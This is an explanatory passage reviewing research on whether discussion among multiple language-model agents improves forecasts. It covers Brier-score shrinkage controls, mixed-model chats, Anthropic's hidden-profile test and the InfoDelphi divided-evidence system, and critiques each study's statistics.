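Discussion can also improve a model's Brier score without adding any information about which events will happen. The score improves if discussion makes an overconfident model's forecasts less extreme, but a simple formula could make the same adjustment.

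*Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025) compares discussion with such a formula. It used 483 yes/no questions from Manifold and six older models, three from Meta's Llama 3 series and three from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Twenty copies of one model talked in pairs over four rounds and then forecast again. The formula moves every forecast p towards 50%:

(1 − λ)p + λ × 0.5

With λ = 0 the forecasts don't change, and with λ = 1 they all become 50%. The researchers chose the best λ on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

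Discussion helped by making overconfident models less confident. With discussion alone, the Brier score of the smallest Qwen model fell from 0.445 to 0.319, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.342 to 0.275. But once the researchers applied the formula to forecasts made with and without discussion, the two sets had nearly the same score, between 0.20 and 0.25.

Without this comparison, a study would have reported a 28% improvement from conversation and probably credited the exchange of arguments. But the comparison does not prove that discussion can never convey information. These models had so little knowledge that even after discussion all six scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. For the smallest Qwen model the best λ was 0.97, which turns a forecast of 99% into 51.5%, so the two methods were almost bound to get the same score. The twenty copies also had no separate evidence to share.

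Another check is whether discussion changes the ranking of events by probability. When λ is below 1, the formula never changes which of two events gets the higher probability. If the events that happened rank higher after discussion than before, the discussion must have done more than make the panel more cautious.

### Short chats between small models

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) let models converse more freely. They put three small, cheap models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a simulated chat room and instructed them to reach a consensus. The models' messages averaged seven words, and each chat lasted at most ten rounds.

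One task was to forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup before the matches took place and without web search. Averaging the forecasts that four groups agreed on was more accurate than averaging the twelve original forecasts for 31 of the 44 results (p = 0.0016). The groups' average was also statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the betting market Polymarket. However, Gemini's own forecasts, averaged without discussion, were more accurate than the groups'.

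The study has no control like the formula above. Here, the control would be a formula that pushes forecasts away from 50%. The market's favourite won 35 of the 44 events. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to be too cautious. If these models started out that way, a chat that made them more confident in favourites would have improved the score on those 35 events even if it contained no useful facts.

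Other tasks in the study separate the effect of reasons from that of numbers. In one, the models looked at photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic discs it held. Seeing the other two models' numbers improved individual estimates, but this could be just because the estimates moved towards the average. Talking improved them more than seeing numbers did (p = 0.0014). It also beat the average of the group's first estimates, with a typical error of a factor of about 2.5 compared with about 2.8.

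Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also formed groups of three copies of the same model for the jar task and for a task of judging scientific papers. For all three models, discussion among copies did no better than averaging their first answers. This replicates Schneider and Schramm's result with newer, though smaller, models. It does not replicate it for forecasts, because every World Cup group mixed different models.

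A user who knows which model is best may not need a discussion. Gemini on its own beat the mixed groups on both the jars and football. But when judging papers, Claude did best and Gemini did worse than the groups, so choosing a model requires a track record on the same kind of question.

### Facts that only one member holds

In most of these experiments the members had the same evidence, so they could exchange only interpretations and background knowledge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a hidden-profile test in which the private facts decide the answer. Four agents running on the same model discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote for one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

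An invented example shows why the task is difficult. Four agents must choose between Anna and Boris. All four know the same three facts in Anna's favour. Four other facts of equal weight favour Boris, but each agent knows only one, different from the others'. Every agent therefore sees three facts for Anna and one for Boris, although the full count favours Boris by four to three. If they vote immediately, Anna wins unanimously. To choose Boris, the agents must share their private facts and then give them more weight than their visible agreement on Anna.

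In groups running on Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on Anthropic's other models. A single agent that received all the facts and decided alone was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it, and the groups went wrong in exchanging it.

The figures of 17% to 36% are about what random voting would produce. If four agents each tossed a coin, the better option would win a majority of at least three votes 31% of the time, assuming a tie counts as a failure. The groups were able to share some facts, since agents who ignored one another's private facts would nearly always have chosen the wrong option.

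Anthropic compares the result with research on people, in which group members either never mention their private facts or stop pressing them once a consensus has formed. It does not report how often each happened among the models, which would help in choosing a remedy. If agents don't mention their facts, a prompt could require each of them to list its evidence before anyone gives an opinion. If they mention the facts and then give way, hiding the others' votes might work better. In the Scalable Delphi study described earlier, the summary included one expert's disagreement, but the dissenter in one panel still gave way.

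Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more helps them with hidden facts but makes them more vulnerable to liars. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 did best on both this test and the one with hidden facts, so a more capable model can evidently handle both problems to some extent. Forecasters can also ask for the document behind a surprising claim and check it.

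### Giving each agent its own evidence

One agent with all the facts did best in Anthropic's test, which suggests that developers should simply put everything in one prompt. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, argue for the opposite. They divided the evidence on purpose, using a system called InfoDelphi on 375 yes/no questions from Polymarket:

1. A program ranks up to 30 documents by how closely their words match the question.
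2. All three agents receive the top half. The program deals out the rest in turn, so with 30 documents each agent sees 15 shared ones and 5 of its own.
3. Each agent, a copy of GPT-5.4 mini, gives a probability and its reasons.
4. Each reads the others' probabilities and reasons, and forecasts again.
5. A formula combines the three final forecasts.

InfoDelphi had a Brier score of 0.178, compared with 0.202 for an ordinary debate in which three agents read all the documents and also forecast twice. Li and colleagues attribute InfoDelphi's better score to the divided evidence, but the two systems also combine forecasts differently. The debate takes a simple average, while InfoDelphi averages the log-odds and weights each forecast by its distance from zero log-odds, so a forecast of 50% has no weight. Forecasts of 90%, 60% and 50% have a simple average of 67%, but InfoDelphi's formula gives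 87%.

Li and colleagues' tests of separate components make it possible to compare like with like:

| Evidence | Simple average | InfoDelphi's formula |
|---|---|---|
| All agents read everything | 0.202 | 0.193 |
| Half shared, half divided | 0.196 | 0.178 |

Dividing the evidence improved the score by 0.006 with a simple average and by 0.015 with the formula. Over three runs, InfoDelphi with GPT-5.4 mini averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the score of 0.178 came from a better run than usual. The 0.006 gain is smaller than that standard deviation, and the 0.015 gain is less than twice its size.

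The evidence that reading others' reasons helps is somewhat stronger. With divided evidence, the second round improved the average score over three runs from 0.208 to 0.189 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek V3.2, but only from 0.209 to 0.204 for the small Llama 4 Scout. In single runs, agents that exchanged numbers without reasons scored 0.211, slightly worse than the 0.206 they scored with no exchange, and a third round worsened the score from 0.178 to 0.196.

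Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They write each agent's error as a weighted sum of an error from the shared documents and an independent error from its own. If h is the shared fraction and both kinds of error are equally large, the correlation between two agents' errors is

h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

This is 1 when the agents share everything and 0.5 when they share half, which would raise the effective number of forecasters from 1 to 1.5. But the equation also gives an agent that shares half the documents half the squared error of one that reads them all. Seeing fewer documents should normally make an agent less accurate, so the argument assumes part of the benefit it is meant to explain.

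### When the agents corrected one another

In one exchange, three agents estimated the probability that buyers had committed between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of a cryptocurrency called Monad. Two had read about a record-breaking sale and answered 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the seller, Coinbase, showing commitments of about $276 million, and answered 1%. After reading the third agent's reasons, the other two also answered 1%, and the correct answer was no. A simple average of the first forecasts would have been 64%.

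This may explain why dividing the evidence could help on the Polymarket questions but not in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's agents had a limited set of facts, and one agent could weigh them all. The Polymarket questions came with up to 30 excerpts, many of them repetitive, and a single agent could easily overlook the one that mattered. On a similar question about another sale, an agent with all the documents answered 95% and was wrong, although one of the documents contained the correct figure.

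The cases also show a weakness in the test. For that other sale, one agent's documents included a Polymarket page stating that the question had resolved no. The agents were finding and sharing reports of something that had already happened, which is easier to settle by argument than a real forecast. With no documents, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.201, about as well as the ordinary debate.

Reading one another's reasons sometimes corrected a mistake that all three agents had made. When asked whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 28 November 2025, they answered between 93% and 97%, because they knew it had come out on 18 November and read "on" as "by". After the exchange, they noticed the exact wording and answered 3%. But when asked whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, all three relied on reports of strikes in June and answered 98%. The exchange raised their forecasts to at least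 99.5%, and the question resolved no, probably because its rules did not count the earlier strikes. All the initial forecasts were above 90%, so a user could not have told from them whether discussion would correct a mistake or reinforce it.
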